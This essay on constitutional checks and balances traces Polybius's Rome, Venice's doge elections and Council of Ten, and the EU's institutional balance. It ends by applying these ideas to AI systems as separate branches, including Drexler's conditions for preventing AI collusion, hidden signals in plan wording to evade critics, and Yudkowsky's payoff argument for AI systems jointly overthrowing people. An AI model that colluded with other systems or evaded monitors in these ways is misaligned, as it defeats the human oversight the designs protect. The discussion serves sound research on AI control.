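Polybius thought that simple governments decay in a fixed order. A people accepts a king because he rules justly, but his heirs grow up with luxury and power, and kingship becomes tyranny. The best men overthrow the tyrant and govern well until their heirs turn aristocracy into oligarchy. The people then take power. Democracy lasts while some citizens remember the oligarchs, but the citizens' grandchildren take freedom for granted, and rich men corrupt them with gifts. Democracy then becomes mob rule, which lasts until a new master appears.

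A mixed constitution shares power among one ruler, a few and the many. In Rome, Polybius identified these with the consuls, the Senate and the people. He thought that mixing them could delay a constitution's decay because each part would stop the others from growing too strong. Lane (2026), in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*, distinguishes this active counterbalancing from earlier Greek ideas, in which democratic and oligarchic rules blend together or merely exist side by side.

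| Part | Main powers | What the others could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Consuls | Command armies, call assemblies | The Senate could refuse supplies or replace them after a year; the people could reject their treaties and make them account for their conduct |
| Senate | Control the treasury, receive embassies, investigate serious crimes in Italy | The people could pass laws against its privileges; a single tribune could stop it from meeting |
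| People | Elect officials, pass laws, decide on war and peace, try capital cases | The Senate controlled public contracts and supplied the judges for large civil cases; the consuls commanded citizens in the field |

Lane describes two opposite objections to this scheme. John Adams, later an American president, thought that Rome had not gone far enough, because three orders can balance one another only if each has its own veto. Thomas Hobbes thought that such a government was really three factions and would lead to civil war. Rome did end in civil war, but for several centuries before that, its parts mostly settled their disputes without one.

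### How the Romans limited their officials

Rome's two consuls served for only a year and could block each other. Ten tribunes protected ordinary citizens. Fordham University's *Roman Constitution Outline* explains that a tribune had no power of command, but could rescue a citizen seized by a patrician (a member of the old noble families) and veto almost any public act. These powers rested on the belief that the tribune was sacred and must not be harmed.

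The veto applied only in Rome and for about a mile around it, while a general in the field had almost unlimited authority over his soldiers. The Romans normally kept the two powers apart by barring armies from the city. If the example authority followed this pattern, its judges could stop an order at headquarters but not an officer who was already inside a vaccine plant.

Modern historians doubt that the parts balanced as neatly as Polybius claimed. BMCR's *The Constitution of the Roman Republic* (2000), a review of a book by Andrew Lintott, reports his view that Polybius described how each part looked to an observer more than how it worked. Lintott also thinks paired offices were less a check than insurance in case one holder died or fell ill. But he believes dividing commands among officials helped control aristocratic rivalry, and he notes that many prosecutions in the late Republic ended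 in conviction.

Lane adds that Polybius left out the voting rules that favoured the rich. In the assembly that elected the consuls, the wealthiest citizens voted first, and officials stopped the vote once the candidates had a majority, so the poorest often did not vote at all. In these elections, the people who were supposed to restrain the Senate were therefore largely men with interests similar to the senators'.

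### How the checks failed after 133 BC

In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to give public land to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill, so Gracchus had the assembly vote Octavius out of office. When Gracchus then sought a second term, a group of senators and their followers clubbed him to death. Both sides had now removed a tribune who opposed them. Several more tribunes died violently over the next half-century.

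Generals also began to keep their commands for longer. Polybius had seen the Senate's power to replace a general after a year as a check, but distant wars lasted longer than a year, and ambitious men learned to get commands from the popular assembly instead. Gaius Marius was consul five years in a row, from 104 to 100 BC, while Germanic peoples threatened Italy. A law of 59 BC gave Julius Caesar a five-year command, and a later law extended his time in Gaul by about five years.

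The prospect of trial after leaving office could make a general less willing to give up his command. Caesar's enemies had threatened to prosecute him once he was a private citizen, although historians disagree about how much this influenced him.

In 88 BC the consul Sulla, later dictator, was preparing to fight Mithridates, a king in Asia Minor, in a war that promised rich plunder. The assembly transferred the command to Marius. When Sulla told his soldiers, they stoned the officers Marius sent to take over, then marched on Rome with Sulla. According to the historian Appian, all but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to go, but this did not stop him because the soldiers were willing to march without them.

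In January 49 BC the Senate ordered Caesar to give up his army and ignored the tribunes who vetoed the order. Caesar marched on Rome, partly, he claimed, to defend the tribunes' rights. When another tribune, Lucius Metellus, tried to keep him out of the treasury, Caesar threatened to kill him and took the money. The veto and the Senate's control of funds both failed because neither Metellus nor the Senate had troops in the city to resist him.

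### Why the soldiers followed their generals

Of these causes, soldiers' loyalty to their generals most affected who controlled armed force. A long command could strengthen that loyalty, but a general could march on Rome without one, and having one did not mean he would. Sulla had led his army for less than two years when it marched on Rome with him. Pompey returned in 62 BC after five years commanding forces against pirates and in the east, and disbanded his army when he landed in Italy. Violence against tribunes weakened their veto inside the city but did not give anyone control of an army.

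BMCR's *The Army in the Roman Revolution* (2008), a review of a book by Arthur Keaveney, explains that soldiers swore their oath to the commander personally and renewed it whenever he changed. This caused little trouble as long as they accepted the state's choice of a new commander. But soldiers also wanted land when they left the army. At first, getting it depended on their general's political power, and they might lose their farms if he lost his position.

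An older explanation mostly blames Marius, who in 107 BC recruited men too poor to meet the usual property requirement. In ACOUP's *Gap Week* (2026), the historian Bret Devereaux argues instead that there were no "Marian reforms" and that the army changed slowly from early in the second century BC until at least the reign of Tiberius, which began in AD 14. Keaveney also thinks that Marius's recruitment did not transform the army, and that poorer and richer soldiers had much the same motives. Founders therefore can't avoid Rome's problem just by hiring well-off guards. Paying guards' pensions from a fund that the director can neither increase nor withhold would help more.

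During the civil wars, soldiers had some power over their generals because they could join a rival. In 40 BC the armies of Octavian and Mark Antony forced them to make peace, and Marcus Lepidus twice lost his whole army to rivals. After Octavian defeated Antony in 31 BC, as noted in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, the soldiers had no rival left to join. In 27 BC the Senate gave Octavian the name Augustus and a ten-year command over provinces that held most of the legions. Consuls, senators and tribunes continued to meet, but none of them could remove him.

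The soldiers of a single enforcer would have only one commander to follow, as Rome's soldiers did after Octavian defeated Mark Antony in 31 BC. Adding a second commander would give them a choice, but Rome had several commanders for most of the half-century before Octavian's victory, and they fought each other until one remained.

### Electing the doge by lot and vote

Venice's head of state, the doge, served for life. From 1268 the nobles chose him through ten rounds of lots and votes, a procedure they kept with only minor changes until 1797. The voters were the members of the Great Council, an assembly of nobles, who were at least 30 years old. There were about 480 of them in 1268. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, set out the numbers:

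| Round | Who took part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Council | Lot | 30 men |
| 2 | The 30 | Lot | 9 men |
| 3 | The 9 | Vote, 7 approvals needed | 40 men |
| 4 | The 40 | Lot | 12 men |
| 5 | The 12 | Vote, 9 approvals needed | 25 men |
| 6 | The 25 | Lot | 9 men |
| 7 | The 9 | Vote, 7 approvals needed | 45 men |
| 8 | The 45 | Lot | 11 men |
| 9 | The 11 | Vote, 9 approvals needed | 41 men |
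| 10 | The 41 | Vote, 25 approvals needed | The doge |

No two members of a family could sit in the same group. In each vote before the last, a candidate needed the approval of at least three quarters of the group, which protected the largest faction from alliances of smaller ones. In the group of 12, for example, three allied factions needed nine members between them to approve a candidate. That left at most three members for any other faction, so at least one of the allies had to be as large or larger.

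To see what the procedure did for minorities, Mowbray and Gollmann assume two competing factions whose members never change sides. A faction with at least 43 members in the Great Council is then certain to win if the lots give it seven of the first nine seats, because it can elect its own members in every later vote. Its chance is about 80% with six seats, 61% with five, 39% with four, 20% with three and zero with fewer.

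Combining these figures with the odds of drawing each number of seats gives a faction's overall chance of winning. In a large council, a faction with 30% of the members wins about 19% of the time, and one with 40% wins about 33% of the time. Neither could win under simple majority voting. A minority could also force the other side to bargain when neither faction had the seven approvals it needed. With 480 voters, this was more likely than not once the minority had 138 members. In *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, Molinari (2020) examines a family of similar rules and argues that they may have contributed to Venice's political stability by sharing representation more fairly.

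The Venetian procedure for electing a doge had a mixed effect on bribery. Under majority voting, a candidate who buys just over half the votes is sure to win. Mowbray and Gollmann's figures imply that under the Venetian procedure he would need to buy about 77% of the council for a 90% chance. But a candidate who bought only 30% would have a 19% chance, compared with none under majority voting. The Venetians could accept that risk because a doge had little power to abuse. The founders of a single enforcer would be unwise to choose its director this way, since one bad director might be impossible to remove.

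Bribing the final 41 voters in advance was difficult because nobody knew who they would be. Molinari notes that Venice also shut the voters away while they deliberated. Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest target was the person drawing the lots. This was a noble until 1328, and after that it was the first boy a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. A faction could have trained a boy and sent him where the official would see him. Founders who use lots could instead combine random numbers from several rival bodies, so that the result is random if at least one of them is honest.

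The votes could also be manipulated. In 1423 Francesco Foscari rose from 17 approvals to 26 between one ballot and the next. His supporters had allegedly backed a hopeless candidate in earlier ballots, which encouraged others to vote for Foscari, and then switched to him all at once.

The ten rounds were probably not all necessary, since Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version with almost identical results. They suggest that the ceremony was long partly so that the nobles could show they took the election seriously and would accept the winner.

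### Limits on the doge and other officials

Each doge swore an oath that listed what he could not do, and the nobles revised the list between reigns. He could not open official letters or negotiate with foreign envoys alone. Six councillors sat with him. Later oaths also barred his close relatives from many offices. From the early sixteenth century, inspectors examined each doge's record after his death and could fine his heirs for his breaches. He also had to pay some state expenses himself, so a noble might prefer not to be elected.

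Doges served for life, but the median doge elected under the 1268 procedure served six years, compared with 11 for earlier doges, perhaps because voters preferred old men. Under that procedure, a doge succeeded someone from his own family only twice. Mowbray and Gollmann do not credit the procedure alone for this, since family succession had already stopped in the eleventh century, when Venice forbade doges to appoint a co-ruler.

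Most other officials served for about a year or less and then had to wait before holding the same office again, so nobody had much time to build a following in one post. But a noble who left one council could usually move straight to another, so a small circle of leading families could rotate through the most important offices. A charter that only bars immediate reappointment to the same post would allow the same rotation.

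### The Council of Ten

In June 1310 a group of nobles under Bajamonte Tiepolo tried to seize power in Venice and failed. The government set up a Council of Ten to deal with the conspirators, initially for about two months. It kept renewing the council, and by the mid-1330s the Ten were permanent. They met in secret, and nobody could appeal against their sentences.

In April 1355 Doge Marino Falier, the head of state, conspired with sailors and artisans to overthrow the nobles and rule as a prince. Informers exposed the plot, and the Ten, with twenty other nobles they had invited to join them, tried Falier and had him beheaded within days. A slower court with public hearings might have given his supporters time to free him.

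The Ten also acted against generals. On land, Venice usually hired foreign captains, who could not hold its political offices, and sent nobles to accompany them. In 1432 the Ten suspected one captain, Carmagnola, of treachery. They invited him to Venice for talks, arrested him there, away from his troops, and had him executed after a secret trial. Rome, by contrast, had tried to replace Sulla while he could still reach his army.

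Venice's Council of Ten did more than punish treason. In 1457 it forced Francesco Foscari to resign after 34 years as doge, although its authority to do so was doubtful. In the sixteenth century, with the help of a panel of additional members, it took over much of the Senate's work on finance and foreign policy.

The Great Council could reverse some of this because it elected both the Ten and the additional members. In 1582 it refused to fill the additional seats, and the Senate recovered much of its control over money and diplomacy. The Great Council did this by withholding votes that the Ten needed every year, without having to overpower them or prove that they had done wrong.

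Venice's Council of Ten began as a check and later absorbed part of another body's powers. It never took over the whole government, probably because each member served for only a year, could not serve consecutive terms and could not sit with a relative. The council also had few armed men of its own. A secret panel with permanent members and its own troops would have been much harder to curb.

### The closing of the Great Council

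Almost nobody in Venice could sit on the council that restrained the Ten. Puga and Trefler (2014) argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that this was a change from the city's earlier history. Growing long-distance trade enriched a broad group of merchants, who used their influence to end a nearly hereditary dogeship in 1032 and to establish a parliament in 1172. They also pushed for new kinds of contract, such as the *colleganza*, in which an investor at home paid for a voyage and shared the profit with the merchant who travelled. A man without wealth of his own could become rich this way.

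Beginning in 1297, a small group of very rich Venetian merchants used their power to keep competitors out. Over almost four decades, they made seats in the Great Council hereditary and restricted access to the most profitable trade. Puga and Trefler documented this with the names of 8,103 council members and records of which families used the *colleganza*. This had a lasting effect on who became doge. Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 doges elected after 1268 came from families that had a seat in 1297.

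The closing may have made Venice more stable, because families sure of their seats had less reason to fight for them. If so, Venice gained that stability by taking opportunities away from other Venetians. The same could happen in the example authority if its founding governments reserved the assembly seats for themselves. They could conscientiously restrain the director and one another while still banning equipment that newcomers needed to make medicines.

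### What their survival can prove

People study Rome and Venice because they lasted, which makes them poor evidence that dividing power makes a government last. A fair test would also count governments that had similar rules but fell early, such as Florence. Florence chose its chief magistrates by lot for two-month terms and barred them and their relatives from returning to office too soon. But from 1434 the Medici family dominated the government for sixty years, largely by influencing which names went into the bags used for the draw.

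Venice also had advantages that founders could not write into a charter. Its lagoon was hard for armies to cross, and trade gave its nobles plenty of wealth to share. Both republics were oligarchies whose rulers knew one another, often intermarried and expected their sons to hold the same offices. Officials from a hundred countries would have fewer such ties, which might make them less likely to collude but also less likely to respect unwritten rules.

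Outside enemies helped hold both republics together. Polybius thought that a common danger made Rome's consuls, Senate and people cooperate, and that in safer times each would still restrain any other that grew too strong. Yet later in the same book he predicted that a state with "uncontested sovereignty" would decay, as citizens competed too fiercely for office and the people demanded more than their share. Rome destroyed Carthage, its greatest rival, in 146 BC, and Gracchus was killed only 13 years later.

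This is a serious warning for a single enforcer, which would have uncontested sovereignty from its first day. But one state's history is not enough to establish that safety caused the decay, and Rome was not united even when it had a foreign enemy. In 88 BC, Sulla marched his army on the city before going to fight Mithridates. Rome also gave its generals large armies and long commands because of its foreign wars. A single enforcer would have no such wars, so its founders could keep its force smaller and its commands shorter, as long as it could still defeat a state that had secretly rearmed.

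## The European Union's balance among its institutions

The European Union makes binding law for 27 countries and relies on their police and courts to enforce it. Unlike Rome and Venice, it has no army that could turn on its government, so founders can study how its institutions restrain one another without also considering an army's loyalty.

### How one rule passes

Suppose the EU wants to ban a toxic chemical from toys. Normally only the European Commission, its executive, can propose the law. National governments nominate the 27 commissioners, one from each country, and the European Parliament approves them as a group. The draft goes to the Parliament, whose 720 members are elected by citizens, and to the Council, made up of national ministers. Both must approve the same text. Approval in the Council usually requires at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's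 population.

National inspectors then take the toys off the shelves. A manufacturer who objects can go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg whether the law is valid. The Parliament, the Commission, the Council and any member government can also ask the Court directly to annul a law, but they must normally do so within two months.

By Montesquieu's standards, the European Union separates tasks badly. The Commission drafts laws, helps enforce them and fines companies that break competition rules, while the Council both makes laws and decides much of foreign policy. The institutions are divided more clearly by the interests they serve. The Commission must promote the general interest of the Union, the Parliament represents citizens, and the Council represents states. Article 13(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* lists the same three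 interests.

This division reflects the EU's history. Governments gave up some of their powers by treaty but wanted a say in how others used them, and citizens began electing the Parliament only in 1979. The division also provides some of the motive to resist other branches that Madison looked for, because a minister who gives way to the Parliament has to answer for it at home. In the example authority, the same few governments may choose the members of all three branches. The EU avoids this only in part, since governments also appoint the Court's judges.

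Article 13(2) requires each institution to stay within the powers the treaties give it. Each must also follow the treaties' procedures, pursue their objectives, and cooperate sincerely with the others. Lawyers call this rule institutional balance, though it does not require the institutions to be equally strong. EUR-Lex's *Institutional balance* traces the rule to a 1958 judgment about scrap metal.

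### How the Court polices the balance

The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a fund that subsidised scrap for steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levy it had to pay into the fund. In *Meroni*, the Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion to make policy. The Court annulled the decision against the company.

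The Court applied this limit more loosely in 2014. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority, a financial regulator, ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave the regulator too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the law limited its use. The regulator could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability and national regulators had failed to deal with it, and any ban would lapse after three months unless renewed. Sven Giegold's *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) concludes that the EU's newest treaty had in effect overruled an older judgment against letting agencies make binding general rules.

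These rulings would help the example authority handle the technical list that its service wants to write. The assembly could let the service add any machine that meets published criteria, without letting it decide what counts as a weapon. The criteria would have to be tight, because the service might see a "threat to security" in almost any laboratory.

A branch also needs a way to defend its powers in court. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Council set limits on radioactivity in food under a treaty article that let the Parliament give only an opinion. The Parliament wanted an article that would have given it more influence, so it sued. The treaty did not list the Parliament among the institutions that could bring such a case, and in 1988 the Court had refused to let it bring one. In 1990 the Court held that the Parliament could sue, but only to protect its own powers. The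 Commission was supposed to defend those powers, but it had proposed the article the Parliament objected to. Governments later wrote the Parliament's right to sue into the treaty.

In 2015 the Court held that the Commission may withdraw a proposed law before the Council has acted on it, if the changes planned by the Parliament and the Council would defeat its purpose. The Commission must give reasons that judges can check, and it has no general veto over laws it dislikes. The case concerned a proposal that would have let the Commission approve loans to neighbouring countries in financial trouble. When the Parliament and the Council moved towards deciding on each loan themselves, the Commission withdrew the proposal, and the Council sued.

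Even so, an institution that controls all proposals can protect its own powers by proposing nothing. If only the service could propose changes to the example authority's rules, the assembly could not narrow the service's powers unless the service proposed it.

The Parliament lost the Chernobyl case in 1991, when the Court decided that the Council had used the right article. The Court also upheld the short-selling law and the withdrawal of the loan proposal. As in *Tadić*, the judges announced limits but let the disputed act stand, so these three cases are weak evidence of whether an institution would have obeyed a ruling against it. A 1980 case is better evidence. The Court annulled a sweetener regulation because the Council had not waited for the Parliament's opinion, and the Council then obtained the opinion and passed the rule again.

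### Removing the Commission

The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a vote of censure, which requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. A tenth of the members can force a vote.

No censure motion has ever passed, but one Commission resigned under threat of censure. In January 1999 the Parliament voted 293 to 232 against censuring Jacques Santer's Commission over fraud and mismanagement. The Parliament and the Commission then agreed to an investigation by a committee of independent experts. Its report, published on 15 March, found among other things that Commissioner Édith Cresson had given her dentist a job as a scientific adviser. Cresson had refused to resign, and nobody had the power to dismiss only her. The Parliament's largest group withdrew its support, and all twenty commissioners resigned that night.

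Ursula von der Leyen's Commission survived four censure votes between July 2025 and January 2026. The first followed the Commission's refusal to release text messages with the vaccine maker Pfizer (Pala, 2026, *EU must release more COVID vaccine procurement information, bloc's court adviser says*). The fourth concerned a trade agreement with South America and failed by 390 votes to 165 (EUobserver, 2026, *Fourth bid to censure von der Leyen in European Parliament fails*). The motion received 30% of the votes for and against, less than half of what it needed. The centre-right, the Socialists and the liberals usually support the Commission, and a liberal member asked who would negotiate with President Trump if it fell.

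These votes fit Levinson and Pildes's argument that parties matter more than branches. Members voted mostly on whether they supported von der Leyen's policies, and the motions came largely from groups that already opposed her. In 1999 the experts' report gave her predecessor's allies facts they could not dismiss as a partisan attack.

### Emergency laws without the Parliament

The Parliament has been more united in defending its lawmaking powers. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt emergency economic measures proposed by the Commission, by qualified majority and without a vote in the Parliament. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the EU hardly ever used such powers before the pandemic. It has since used Article 122 to lend money for wage subsidies, cap gas prices and finance weapons.

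The weapons scheme, called SAFE, offers member states up to 150 billion euros in loans. The Commission proposed it on 19 March 2025, and the Council adopted it on 27 May. Eunews (2025) reported that the Parliament's legal committee voted 20 to 0, with three abstentions, to recommend going to court. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said that the Parliament did not object to the loans themselves. The Parliament sued on 20 August, arguing that the law should have been based on Article 173, which covers industrial policy and gives the Parliament an equal say, and that the Council had not properly explained its choice of legal basis.

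This is the kind of conduct Madison hoped for, since members defended their institution against a policy they liked. They also gave up little by doing so. The European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry* explains that Parliament asked the Court to keep the scheme in force until the ruling, so nobody had to vote against rearming during a war.

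The case was still pending in spring 2026. In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze predicted then that the Court would uphold the scheme but warned that emergency procedures were becoming normal. Meanwhile the lending has gone ahead. The Commission approved the first eight proposals in January 2026, and although the scheme is an emergency measure, its loans can run for 45 years.

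Article 122 can also remove a government's veto. Keeping Russia's central bank assets frozen used to require all 27 governments to agree every six months, so any one of them could end the freeze. On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to freeze the assets by qualified majority, without the six-monthly renewals. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, calls the new freeze temporary "but possibly indefinitely" so. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy, which the treaties require governments to decide unanimously. The old rule was also risky, because a single government could demand favours in return for each renewal. But the Council avoided that rule by reclassifying the measure, without amending the treaty.

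The Court's power to review foreign policy is also limited. The Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* (2026) reports that in September 2026 EU judges dismissed a Hungarian challenge to the use of interest on the frozen assets for military aid to Ukraine, ruling that they had no jurisdiction. If the example authority's charter made a similar exception for strategic decisions, it could prevent the court from reviewing almost everything the service does.

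### Fines and national courts

When a country breaks EU law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. If the country ignores the judgment, a second case can end in a fine. In urgent disputes, judges can order a country to stop what it is doing before they decide the case, and fine it for every day it disobeys.

In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint that the mine was draining groundwater. Poland never stopped mining, and in September the Court fined it 500,000 euros a day. The total had reached about 68 million euros by the time the two countries settled in February 2022. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU payments to Poland.

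Poland also ignored an order to suspend a chamber that disciplined judges, and from late 2021 the Court fined it 1 million euros a day. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but did not carry out other parts of the order. The Court halved the daily fine in April 2023, and the total had reached roughly 550 million euros when the fine ended that June. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary 200 million euros, plus 1 million a day until it obeyed a 2020 judgment on asylum seekers. Orbán's government refused to pay, and the Commission again deducted the money.

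The EU can collect a fine by deducting it from a country's EU funds, but this may not make the country obey. If a mine is worth 2 million euros a day to a government, a fine of 500,000 euros a day only makes the mine less profitable. The EU also cannot deduct more than it owes the country.

Withholding funds puts more money at stake, but it gives the Commission more room to bargain. On 13 December 2023 it released about 10.2 billion euros to Hungary, the day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The Parliament sued, and in February 2026 an adviser to the Court proposed annulling the release, arguing that the Commission may pay only once the required reforms are in force and working (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). After Orbán's defeat, the EU lifted separate anti-corruption curbs on Hungary's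 funding (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). The withheld money may have helped Magyar's campaign, but Hungarians had many other reasons to vote Orbán out.

National courts often do more than fines to make governments follow EU law. Since the 1960s the Court of Justice has held that people can rely on many EU rules directly in national courts, and that these rules override conflicting national law. A government that wants to ignore such a rule may have to defy its own courts, whose orders the police normally carry out. This is why the independence of Polish judges mattered to the whole Union.

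National judges can also resist the Court of Justice. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a programme under which the European Central Bank had bought more than 2 trillion euros of government bonds. The Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges called the 2018 ruling incomprehensible and held that it did not bind them, because the Court of Justice had not properly examined whether the programme's economic side effects were proportionate to its aim. They ruled that Germany's own central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed within three months that these effects were proportionate.

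The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 but closed them that December, after the German government promised to respect the priority of EU law. Neither court gave up its claim to final authority. The German ruling forced the bank to explain the purchases, but it also gave other governments an example to cite when they wanted to disobey.

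### If members could not resist or leave

Britain left the EU in 2020, and any other member may do the same. The EU's institutions can push a country only so far, because it might leave and because they need national officials to carry out their decisions. Germany's judges had leverage over the bond purchases because Germany's central bank made some of them, much as European judges had leverage over UN sanctions in the Kadi case. A single global enforcer with its own force could ignore such courts, and its members could not escape it by leaving.

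The Commission's obedience to the Court is therefore weak evidence about how an armed service would behave. If the Commission tried to keep enforcing an annulled ban on toys, national inspectors could stop removing the toys. But the example authority's service would have its own inspectors and weapons.

The right to sue does not depend on an exit or on foreign allies. The example authority's charter could let each branch, and perhaps any third of the assembly, sue when another branch takes over its powers. This would expose a gradual takeover early, while the service still had reasons to obey. *Meroni*'s limit on delegation would also help expose it early, because the limit gives judges a definite point at which to object. Separate constituencies would still be useful, since a bloc that controlled the governments would also have to win over an elected chamber.

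The temptation to use emergency procedures would also remain, and would probably be stronger. The EU's governments turned to Article 122 even though the Parliament could sue them and national judges were watching. A service that deals with hidden weapons every week could describe much of its ordinary work as an emergency. The charter should therefore let the court rule on the choice of procedure within days, before the service acts on it.

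Fines would work differently. The assembly could deduct a penalty from the service's budget each day it disobeyed the court, which would hurt a service that had to buy fuel and pay wages. But this would have no effect on a service that had stockpiled what it needed or was willing to seize the money.

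## AI systems as separate branches

Fines restrain officials who need money, and court orders restrain officers who fear prosecution. AI systems may have no use for money or a career, so founders who gave them the work of the assembly, the service and the court could not rely on most of the personal motives that Madison did. But the founders would gain control that nobody has over human officials, because the designers of an AI system can choose what it learns, which other systems it can talk to, and whether it remembers its past decisions.

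### Four jobs for different systems

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks this control is enough to get useful work from AI systems that nobody trusts. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he divides a large task into four jobs. Competing AI models propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems with it. Specialised AI agents carry out the plan in small steps, competing to deliver reliable results on time and within budget. Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can then revise the plan.

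Suppose the example authority's inspectors find suspicious vessels at a vaccine plant. Three models from different companies might propose sealing the vessels, testing them again or destroying them. An adviser might point out that the plant makes the region's only measles vaccine. If the judges choose sealing, a machine fits the seals, and a separate system compares the machine's camera footage with the order.

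Drexler calls this an agency architecture. It resembles a human organisation, and he argues that neither the parts nor the whole is "a superintelligent AI". People keep the power to choose. But judges who cannot assess a plan must rely on their advisers, and if every adviser hides the same flaw, the judges will probably approve the plan. AI systems could then jointly misuse their separate approvals, as Alexander's three key-holders could.

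### What makes collusion easier or harder

Many writers assume that advanced AI systems would collude against people. Drexler answers that this depends on conditions that designers can largely control:

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a refusal | The plot works without everyone | One refusal ruins the plot |
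| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Only through a few narrow channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Not shared |

The rule for handling an objection can matter a great deal. Suppose ten AI critics examine a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 50% chance of joining a plot to hide the danger. If six votes are enough to approve the plan, the plot succeeds 38% of the time. If a single objection sends the plan to the judges, all ten critics must join, which happens about one time in a thousand. But critics also object by mistake. If each independently objects to 5% of harmless plans, the judges will have to examine about 40% of them.

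Repeated decisions make it easier for plotters to hold one another to their promises, and long terms on a court can have the same effect. Drexler would therefore use fixed models that treat each problem as new, since a system without memory cannot punish another for breaking a promise. But it also cannot notice that the service has asked for slightly more power every month, which is how absorption often begins. People would have to keep a record of those requests in an archive that no model can edit.

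Limiting communication between the models is also difficult, because a critic has to read the plan, and the model that wrote it could hide a signal in the wording. Another system could rephrase every plan before the critics see it, but it might lose an important detail.

Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the conditions in the last column. Using different models produces better alternatives, independent critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models give stable results. But some commercial pressures work against these conditions. Running many copies of the best model is cheaper than maintaining ten different ones, and customers like assistants that remember their earlier work.

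### AgentCity

AgentCity, a 2026 design, divides power among AI agents, software and people. The agents belong to different owners and work together over the internet. They make the rules for their joint work, software carries out the rules, and people judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that run automatically and that anyone can read.

At least five agents must sponsor a proposal. The agents debate for up to three rounds and then rank all the proposals, and the vote counts only if at least 60% of the agents take part. Software rejects a winning proposal that exceeds the budget or breaks the separation between the branches. Agents then bid for the work. The agent that does the work must lock in a record of its actions before anyone evaluates the result. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, amend the constitution and impose penalties.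 The penalties fall on an agent's owner, which gives the owner a reason to correct the agent.

The rankings also help expose voting blocs, since agents that have agreed how to vote will submit similar lists. When there are few proposals, lists can match by chance. Five proposals can appear in 120 orders, so if 200 agents voted at random, about 166 of the 19,900 pairs would match exactly. With ten proposals there would almost certainly be no exact matches. But honest agents do not vote at random, and two agents that run on the same AI model may produce the same ranking without having agreed to.

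AgentCity's designers planned to test it with 200 simulated agents, 15% of them adversarial, sharing a limited pool of resources. They would compare four versions, from no rules to the complete design, and run each ten times for 200 rounds. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, including a voting bloc of five, and remove 20 of the agents with the best reputations. They predicted that the complete design would finish more than 80% of its projects and detect at least 80% of such voting blocs within two rounds of lawmaking. When they published the plan, they had run only pilots with five agents.

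Even good results would be weak evidence that differently built AI systems can check one another, because the designers planned to run the agents mainly on one AI model and repeat only part of the experiment on others. The experiment would also use fixed rules in place of the human panel. The designers assume the clerk agents, which manage the debates and turn proposals into contracts, are trustworthy. They acknowledge that nothing in the design would help if the human panel were corrupt and most of the agents were hostile.

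### Would far smarter systems cooperate?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Drexler's approach in an online exchange with him. Yudkowsky thinks that if people set 20 systems, all much smarter than themselves, to check one another, it is hubris to expect the systems to betray each other when they can do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy that their designers never considered. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could simulate the others and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People could not join in, because they cannot predict the systems nearly as well as the systems can predict one another.

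Giving the systems different goals would not necessarily prevent a pact. Suppose two systems want to use the world in completely different ways. Controlling it is worth 1 to each, losing it to the other is worth 0, and staying under human control is worth 0.1. If they overthrow people together and toss a coin for the world, each gets 0.5 on average, so both prefer the pact. If people might discover the plot and delete both systems, which is worth 0 to each, they still prefer the pact as long as its chance of success is above 20%.

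The pact stops being worthwhile if the two systems' goals are opposed enough. If winning the world is worth 1 to each system and losing it to the other is worth −1, the coin toss is worth 0 on average, and both do better under human control. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods could give two systems exactly opposite goals.

Drexler objects that Yudkowsky's argument assumes 20 agents with lasting goals. He regards intelligence as a property of a system, like skill at prediction, and thinks many intelligent systems would not be minds in Yudkowsky's sense. A language model trained to predict text can contain a great deal of knowledge, and even imitate an agent, without having any goal for what happens after it answers. Such a system would have nothing to gain from a pact. Drexler also thinks that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that general claims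 about "smart entities" fall short of one.

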